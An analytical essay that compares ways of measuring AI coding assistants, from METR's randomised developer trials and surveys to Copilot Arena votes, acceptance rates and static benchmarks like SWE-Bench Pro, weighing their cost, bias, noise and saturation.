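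Records also go missing. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial, begun in April 2023, when it laid off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. Microsoft, which collected the usage data, then stopped logging some of it, so Cui and colleagues had to guess when people in the control group began using Copilot. Their estimate for this trial is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, which is very weak evidence by itself. Including it would lower the combined estimate from a 26% increase to a 21% increase.

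Repeated studies can also differ because participants remember the task and because programmers get used to working with AI. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, working without AI was normal, and few of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up. By the following April, developers in the control group were asking for it, and Microsoft ended the trial early. A researcher who recruits a control group today is asking people to give up a tool they use every day.

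### What happens when researchers do repeat a study

Language researchers have tested whether studies with human judges give similar results when repeated. In a typical study, people read texts written by several AI systems and rate them or pick the best. Such a study should be much easier to repeat than a productivity trial, because each judgement is quick and the texts stay the same.

The ReproHum project set out to repeat such evaluations, and its report, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), found that only 13% of the papers were usable. Reiter (2023), one of the researchers, gives the details in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*. The team picked 116 papers from leading venues, and none contained enough information to repeat the experiment. They wrote to the authors, received replies about 45 papers and got what they needed for 15. They then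 chose six experiments and eventually found flaws in all of them, including software bugs, mistakes in randomisation, and published results that didn't match the data. All six came from authors who had replied, so the other experiments may well be worse.

Later rounds of the project did repeat experiments. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new repeats. In one experiment, people chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Two laboratories repeated it, and both found the same ranking of all four systems as the first study, with nearly the same scores.

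Another experiment produced different results when it was repeated. Two judges checked definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. In the original study, they agreed that there were errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems had almost disappeared. In a third case, one laboratory confirmed the original finding about which of two summarising systems was better, and another found the opposite.

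Belz and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for small samples. They consider values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. Of the 26 evaluations in their table for 2023 to 2025, eight are below 10, 13 are between 10 and 30, and five are above 30. Results tended to be more reproducible with more judges and simpler questions. The evaluation of definitions had only two judges, and deciding whether a scientific statement is true is hard.

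The project first tried to match every detail of the original experiments, but later gave this up as infeasible. Its organisers argue that a sound result should survive small changes in procedure anyway. I think the same standard suits coding trials, because few people are interested in a result that holds only for one particular web server.

 

### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR began a near-replication of its first trial. METR (2026) kept the main design of randomly assigning developers' own tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The tools were newer, and many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and included smaller and less mature projects.

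METR estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (interval from −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' result is far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial, and better tools are an obvious explanation.

METR nevertheless calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. Its main concern is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR thinks this increase came mainly from higher expectations of AI and partly from the lower pay. If the people who refused are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial underestimates the benefit to developers in general.

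Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This probably makes AI look less useful too. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks are the quicker ones, and the average time without AI is too low.

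Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour and both finish, recording an hour for each task counts the same hour twice. Recording half an hour for each would be fairer, but few people can accurately work out afterwards how they split their attention. The recorded times could be too high or too low, depending on what each developer writes down.

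### How withheld tasks hide a benefit

A simple example shows how large the bias from withheld tasks could be. Suppose that all tasks would take equally long without AI. AI would save 80% of the time on 30% of the tasks and 5% on the rest. The average saving is:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%

If developers withhold every task in the first group, the trial contains only tasks with a 5% saving, so its estimate is 5%. Random assignment still gives a correct estimate for the tasks that developers submitted. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make that estimate more precise.

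The gap between the actual time saved and the trial's estimate grows if the withheld tasks are also longer. If each withheld task would take three times as long as each of the others when done without AI, AI would save 47% of the total time, but the trial would still measure a saving of 5%.

But developers withhold tasks on which they *expect* a large saving, and METR's first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. If the withheld tasks would save only 12%, the true average in the example is 7.1%, and the bias hardly matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the public data, found a 12% saving on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 6% overall. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

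TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD describes this as a deliberately generous guess. The guess can't account for missing tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as the 20-hour one above. METR's survey doesn't fill this gap, because it shows how many developers withheld tasks but not how many tasks they withheld or how long those would have taken.

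METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. This seems likely, but the trial is weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown since early 2025. The two METR trials also differ in tools, pay, projects and developers' willingness to take part, so they are hard to compare for the same reason that the freelancers and the Google engineers are.

### Would another design work better?

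METR lists six alternatives. The most direct fix for withheld tasks is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues did, because developers can't hold back a task they didn't choose. But the result then depends largely on which task the researchers pick. In the example above, a task from the first group would show an 80% saving and one from the second group 5%. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing many tasks at random from real projects, but participants would then work on unfamiliar code, where an assistant may help more than on code they know well.

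Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay would still let developers work on their own projects. Someone who won't give up AI for months might do so for a week at $150 an hour. A short trial also makes it easier to get developers to commit to a full list of tasks before they know which ones they must do without AI. This looks like the best way to save the original design, although it costs more per hour and one week may not be typical of a developer's work.

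METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back tasks they hoped to do with AI later. But this design would have less statistical power, and it would make recruiting harder because half the developers would have to work entirely without AI. The Microsoft experiment used this kind of assignment and ended early because the control group wanted Copilot.

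METR plans to use other methods that don't require anyone to give up AI: questionnaires, records of everyday work (including transcripts of sessions with agents), and automated tests of what agents can do alone. These are cheaper and avoid the refusals, but they lack the randomised comparison that justified the trial's cost. Questionnaires depend on developers' own estimates of the time saved, records lack a matching group without AI, and automated tests leave out the developer.

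Researchers could keep random assignment by comparing two assistants instead of AI with no AI. Few developers would refuse to take part, because everyone would have a tool. The trial would show whether a new assistant is better than an old one, which buyers often want to know. It would not show how much either helps compared with working by hand, and it would need a very large sample if the two performed similarly.

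## Can users' ratings and self-reports replace timed work?

A timed trial needs thousands of tasks to separate two similar assistants, whereas a programmer can say in a few seconds which of two answers looks better. Researchers can collect quick feedback of this kind by recording votes between two outputs, counting how many suggestions people accept, or sending out a questionnaire. All three methods draw on people who use the tools, but none measures how long the work takes.

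### Voting inside the editor

For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that collects votes while people do their own programming. When the programmer pauses for half a second, the extension gets code completions from two models and shows them one above the other, in random order and without naming the models. Pressing Tab inserts the top completion and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. If the programmer ignores both and keeps typing, there is no vote.

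The extension waits for both models to finish, so that people don't vote for a model just because it is faster. The wait then depends on the slower model, and people vote less often when they have to wait. Chi and colleagues estimated the delay for each pair of models from past data and showed the fast pairs more often. This cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

Many chat models also struggled to fill a gap in the middle of a file, repeating nearby code or getting the formatting wrong. The researchers had each model write a longer snippet that overlapped the surrounding code, then removed the overlap automatically. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate on a gap-filling test from 7.4% to 49%. Users were therefore voting on a model plus this extra software, much as a benchmark scores a model plus its harness.

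Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people, who got free completions but no pay. That is about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The missing votes are hard to interpret because both completions may have been bad, or the programmer may have kept typing without reading them. Votes also don't measure what happened afterwards, such as whether the code worked or how long it took to fix.

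### From votes to a ranking

Copilot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ. The probability that model i beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It can rank two models that were never compared directly by using the opponents they have in common. In Copilot Arena, DeepSeek Coder came first with a strength of 0.07, and GPT-4o mini came last with −0.15. According to the formula, DeepSeek Coder should beat GPT-4o mini only about 55% of the time.

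Differences this small take many votes to detect. If one model's true win rate against another is p, the number of votes needed to distinguish it from 50% is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

At 5% significance and 80% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.84, as in the formula for timed trials. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 4,900 votes per pair of models, and 51% takes 19,600. The median vote in Copilot Arena took seven seconds, so 4,900 votes take less than ten hours of people's time in total, far less than a timed trial. However, a 52% win rate can't be converted into minutes saved.

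Copilot Arena collected an average of about 260 votes for each of the 45 possible pairs of models. Bradley-Terry uses these votes more efficiently than separate comparisons would, because a vote against any opponent helps to estimate a model's strength. Even so, five of the ten models had similar estimated strengths in the middle of the ranking. The confidence intervals are probably also a little too narrow, because Chi and colleagues treated the votes as independent even though the average user cast seven.

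Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Randomising the order stops this preference from favouring any one model, but the preference still makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose that being on top multiplies a completion's odds of winning by the same factor in every comparison. A model that would otherwise win 60% of the votes then wins only about 55%, and detecting its lead takes four times as many votes.

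### Who votes, and on what?

Copilot Arena's ranking of models barely correlated with those of three static benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It was closer to the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena (0.62), a website where people type any prompt and vote between two anonymous replies. Chi and colleagues think this is because human feedback captures things that benchmarks miss. They may be right, but a comparison of at most ten models is weak evidence. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7, and 0.62 with one from about 0 to 0.9.

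Copilot Arena's users wrote in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their work was the sort of algorithm puzzle that benchmarks often contain. The type of task also seemed to affect which model won. Of 90 win rates, 28 changed by more than about 17 percentage points between algorithm puzzles and ordinary front-end or back-end work, while only 6 changed that much between Python and other languages. Some of these changes must be noise, since each comparison uses a small part of the votes, but a ranking based mostly on puzzles may be a poor guide for a team that builds websites.

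The voters were volunteers, and many presumably came from the open-source communities where the researchers advertised. They had to turn off any other completion tool and let the extension send their current file to outside companies. The sample probably lacks people whose employers forbid this, including many of the professionals whom buyers care about.

Voters also have to judge code by looking at it, which means reading long passages and working out in their heads what the code would do, as Zhuo, Grundy and colleagues (2025) note in *BigCodeArena*. Their own voting site runs the code so that voters can see the result. This should help a lot with a web page or a game, but a voter who clicks around for a minute still won't notice a security hole.

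### How companies can game a public ranking

A high place on a well-known leaderboard is good publicity, so companies have a reason to optimise for votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena votes. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

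Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the entries are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the highest of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. In a second test, two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097.

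LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the intervals for the identical entries overlap, so the two scores are consistent. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%.

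The operators have a good case about the simulation, since Singh and colleagues give its result as 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. But 11 points can matter on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other. New votes also correct only for luck, not for the company having picked the version that this site's voters liked best.

LMArena considers that a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it also helps users depends on how well votes track usefulness, and Llama 4 is a discouraging example. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly released version to the site.

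Companies can also train on Chatbot Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The site's operators correctly reply that the experiment doesn't show what human voters would prefer, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model judges the answers. The experiment does show that a model can learn to do well on this kind of prompt without becoming much better in general.

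Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the operators' first reply had not addressed cherry-picking. In their longer reply, the operators promise that if a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that every score be published permanently.

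### Acceptance rates

The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Makers of completion tools can calculate it from their normal logs, without showing users a second output or asking them questions.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), who all worked at GitHub, compared the logs of 2,047 GitHub Copilot users with their answers to a questionnaire about productivity in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. Users accepted 27% of suggestions. Of all the measures in the logs, this acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive users felt, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the rate explains about 6% of the variation in their answers.

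Later work has overstated this finding. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites the study as showing that the two "strongly" correlate. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that Copilot's acceptance rate rose over several months, and presents the rise as part of strong evidence that the tool greatly affects productivity. The rate could also have risen because users began checking suggestions less carefully.

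*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how carefully 55 first-year programming students checked a completion tool's suggestions. The tool occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that decreased a counter when the student needed to increase it. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong lines (a correlation of 0.73), partly because someone who accepts everything will accept the mistakes too. But they did not pass more of the task's tests, and the correlation of −0.10 is too close to zero to mean much with 55 people. Professionals may well be more careful than first-year students.

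An acceptance rate also doesn't account for the time users spend reading suggestions. In the GitHub data, the average user saw about 22.5 suggestions per hour of programming and accepted 6.2. If reading each suggestion takes three seconds, each accepted one has to save about 11 seconds to make up for the reading time. The logs don't record reading time or time saved.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that a company could raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone, for example by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves in turn. Of 100 suggestions, users would reject 73 first halves, accept the other 27, and then accept their 27 second halves. The rate would rise from 27% to 43% even though users accepted the same code. The main measure in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, the share of all characters that the tool inserted, would not rise with this trick, but it does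 not measure time either.

The survival of accepted code had almost no correlation with how productive users felt. On average, 64% of the suggestions a user accepted were unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. A plausible explanation from Ziegler and colleagues is that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. This also means that neither survival rate can be read as a measure of quality.

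### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Researchers can ask users directly how much they benefit from AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. Most of its main questions were about the value of their work, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For example, METR asked respondents how many months it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

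The median answers to these questions implied that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was a factor of 3.

METR had expected this difference, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3.9 times. But the academic would never have built the website by hand, and the website may not be worth much.

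Large savings on single tasks can also shrink when averaged over all the work. METR (2026) starts from an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. If such tasks account for 11% of the work, a standard economic formula gives an output gain of about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, since the particular tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of their jobs.

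The survey's consistency checks had mixed results. METR removed 10 of 359 responses for problems such as impossible working hours, and the answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated. But the answers to the questions about months and about the fraction of value differed noticeably, when they should have been nearly equivalent. Such checks can catch careless answers but not a mistake that someone makes consistently.

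METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Seven people gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first trial had thought AI saved them time when it had slowed them down, though the staff may also have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did could easily be unusually keen on AI.

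Respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. This is about what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, so the new survey may contain the same error. It also relies on memory, as does Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, in which staff recall what share of their work involved AI 12 months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points.

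The survey wasn't especially cheap either. About 70% of respondents were paid an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. That is two thirds of the estimated wage bill for METR's first trial, although the survey covers far more people and kinds of work.

Another way to check such answers is to ask what people would give up. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people named more than their estimated salary. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, depending on their answers and chance, to give people a reason to answer honestly.

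### What ratings can support

Votes are a reasonable way to choose between two completion styles, because the programmer who reads the completions all day is the best judge of which is more pleasant. Questionnaires can show how much people trust an assistant. METR, for example, surveyed people about what permissions they give their agents and how they review the results. Neither use requires knowing how much time the assistant saves.

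Ratings can also help a company choose between versions of a product. Valerie Chen's *Human-Centered Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes such tests with more than 15,000 users of the agent OpenHands. Users don't press Tab to accept an agent's work, as they do with autocomplete suggestions, and a follow-up message could mean that the work was good or bad. The researchers therefore asked users for a rating each time the agent stopped, and trained a program to predict the missing ratings. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet raised satisfaction by 5.9%. Making the agent summarise its history sooner, which costs less, had no statistically significant effect. That result can help a company decide whether to adopt the cheaper setting, provided the test was large enough to detect a drop that would matter.

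Users' ratings don't establish that a tool saves time, because people can like a tool that doesn't make them faster. In a small trial by Vaithilingam and colleagues, most participants preferred Copilot although it had no clear effect on how long they took. The user study RealHumanEval also found that programmers' preferences did not correspond to their performance.

Votes also can't show whether assistants save time, and collecting more votes doesn't help. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every strength β doesn't change the predicted win rates. Ten assistants that each save an hour a day could produce the same leaderboard as ten that each waste an hour. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how long the work takes without an assistant.

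## How cheap and repeatable are static benchmarks?

Running one coding model through a static benchmark usually costs between a hundred and a few thousand dollars, far less than a user trial. But a second run can easily score a few points higher or lower. The tasks are also expensive to write and check, and the best models soon solve nearly all of them.

### What one run costs

Most of the cost of running a benchmark comes from using the model. Companies that host models charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and an agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again can use millions of tokens on one task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about $1.84 per attempt, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service.

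Coding tasks tend to cost more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the same leaderboard's cost records and found that the median run through 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $163, or $3.26 per task. Claude Opus 4.1 cost up to $32 per task, and DeepSeek R1 as little as $0.08.

Testing more recent models costs about the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and tested current models on the 642 tasks it kept. The runs with published costs averaged $2.30 to $3 per task, or about $1,500 to $1,900 per run.

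In the earlier illustration based on METR's data, a user trial needed 180 tasks per arm to detect a 20% difference in working time. Adding one more assistant to that trial would cost about $36,000 in wages, roughly 20 times as much as a benchmark run, which doesn't measure working time.

The benchmark is also much faster. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, so running 642 tasks one after another could take 22 days, but the tasks can run at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. By contrast, the developers in METR's first trial needed about two months for most of their tasks.

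Longer tasks could narrow the difference in cost between static benchmarks and user studies. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line work, allows eight hours per task. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. If tokens cost 50 cents per million on average, these runs would cost $10,800 and $3,250.

Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga suggests keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that nearly all agents pass or fail does little to distinguish them. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. When Ndzomga tested reduced task sets on agents with an unfamiliar harness, the best selection method still ranked about 90% of agent pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. The other 10% are presumably mostly pairs with similar scores, which buyers are likely to need help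 choosing between.

### Building and repairing the tasks

Someone has to get the benchmark working before the first run. Kapoor and colleagues say this could take a person-week per benchmark before they built a shared harness. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000, more than the run itself costs. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built 731 containers from 2.3 terabytes of software images. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

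Checking the tasks costs much more than running them. Dan and colleagues hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in SWE-Bench Pro. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, those hours would cost about $61,000, close to that trial's estimated wage bill of $74,000. This figure excludes the time of the researchers who ran the project. When OpenAI audited the same benchmark, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, 1,430 reviews in all.

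However, every model tested afterwards benefits from the repairs. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems, so the engineers' time cost about $5,500 per system. If 100 systems are eventually tested on the benchmark, the cost will fall to about $610 each. The wages in a user trial can't be shared this way.

### Why a rerun gives a different score

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. Testers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Two runs can still differ because servers process many requests together, and small rounding differences can change which token is most likely.

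Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. They ran three downloadable models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same harness at temperature zero.

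A small difference early in a run can decide the result. In one task, the model had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python library for websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then proposed to "search for" the class, searched a single file, and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it proposed to "check" the source code, searched the whole folder, and solved the task.

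Testers can average several runs, and the formula for the size of a user trial also gives the number of runs they need if σ is the standard deviation between runs, which had a median of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. At $1,500 to $1,900 per run, nine runs cost about $13,500 to $17,100 per model, more than a third of the $36,000 for another arm of a user trial.

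This may overstate the cost for the best current models. None of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged above 64%, and the scores of a model that solves nearly every task have less room to vary. Still, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard eight times would cost $320,000. It warns that reliable testing could become affordable only to the companies that build the models.

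The harness can affect scores more than chance does. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. CAIS ran both models in the same simple harness, which offers only a command line, and got 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, reversing their order. With OpenAI's Codex harness, CAIS got 54.7% for GPT-5.4, so the harness explains a good part of the gap between OpenAI's score and the one from the simple harness.

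Few customers will use GPT-5.4 in a common harness, even though testing models that way seems fairer. Testers also can't correct for a weak harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the effect depends on the model. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses each. GLM-5.3's scores differed by at most 0.9 points, while Inkling's differed by 7.5.

Computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource limits. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended memory and processing power. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that hadn't been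 possible under tighter limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing several large Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Time limits can also affect scores. In Dan and colleagues' tests, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 attempts reached the 50-minute limit and 13 of those failed, so more time could have raised its score by up to 2 points.

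Some changes are outside the tester's control. Updates to hosted models affect both benchmarks and user studies, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies update their models without notice. Services that resell access to models may also supply a compressed version. The grading program can change too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a correction to the grading of a customer-service benchmark that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

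Benchmarks are much easier to repeat than user studies. Testers can publish the harness, the limits and every patch, and can run the model again to measure how much its score varies. But a single score published without these details is hard to reproduce.

### The sampling error of a pass rate

A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. If two models have pass rates p₁ and p₂ on n tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

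√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, calculates a confidence interval for the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 80.0% and 69.2% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The 10.8-point lead has a standard error of 2.26 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.4 to 15.2 points.

But the results aren't really independent, because both models attempted the same tasks and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A task-by-task comparison takes this into account. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first model solved, and c the number that only the second solved. The difference in pass rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

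√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Tasks that both models solved or both failed affect the calculation only by counting towards n. Here b − c is 79, and the precision depends on how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. In the median pair, the stronger system also solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The table shows what the same overlap would mean for the two Claude models.

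| Overlap between the models | Solved only by Fable 5 | Solved only by Opus 4.8 | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if independent | 180 | 101 | 6.4 to 15.2 points |
| Fable 5 solves 93.5% of what Opus 4.8 solves | 112 | 33 | 7.7 to 13.9 points |
| Fable 5 solves everything Opus 4.8 solves | 79 | 0 | 8.6 to 13.1 points |

With the 93.5% overlap, comparing results task by task gives as much precision as doubling the number of tasks would if the results were independent. This comparison requires no extra runs, but testers have to publish each task's result as well as the total.

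Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. One system that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of 500 tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points for a single run. Its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging many runs would therefore reduce the standard error only to about 1.5 points, because every run would use the same 500 tasks.

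Even with paired comparisons, a benchmark can't separate models that are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues tested the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant differences. The top two systems had each solved 396 tasks. Separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. If that many tasks were available, running them at $3 each would cost $78,000 per model.

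*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. When it weights each code project equally and corrects for the number of comparisons, it cannot distinguish between the two entries in any of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

Benchmarks distinguish models more reliably when their scores are further apart. On the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 23 pairs of models with neighbouring scores. A large benchmark can therefore reliably separate a strong model from a weak one, but the difference between first and second place is weak evidence that the first model is better.

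### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all the tasks that can be solved. After that, it can't show which of them is better or how fast they are improving. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an average of about 7 points a month. On the repaired version from October 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Part of the increase from 80.3% to 99.4% comes from the repairs, so the two scores don't belong on the same trend line.

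Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 hard tasks, but even these didn't separate the top four systems. They argue that the benchmark is still useful for cheaper models, whose scores are more spread out, and for checking that an update to an agent hasn't broken anything. That seems right, but people are mostly interested in how the best models score on a new benchmark.

Removing the easy tasks doesn't make closely ranked systems easier to tell apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish any of them. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks on which the top 20 systems' results differed, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. They still couldn't separate any neighbouring pair, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks on which both systems did equally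 well.

A short useful life raises a benchmark's construction cost per model. If a coding benchmark cost $400,000 to build (METR's estimate for a biology benchmark) and 40 models were tested on it before it saturated, construction would add $10,000 per model, at least five times the price of a run on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Replacing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress, and extending the trend means running the old models on the new tasks, which is possible only if those models are still available.

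### Refreshed and private task sets

Maintainers can replace tasks gradually instead of building a new benchmark. Terminal-Bench's maintainers call building one from scratch "enormously challenging" and now update theirs continuously. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that had become too easy and two that had public solutions.

The drawback of revising a benchmark is that old and new scores may not be comparable. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench changed 28 tasks for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored 12.1 points higher on this version than on version 2.0. A reader who missed the version number could easily mistake the increase for an improvement in the model.

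Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to prevent such mistakes. When the first number changes, testers must run the models again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade saved answers, and when the third changes, old scores still count. Rerunning 20 models at $2,000 each would cost $40,000 every time the first number changes.

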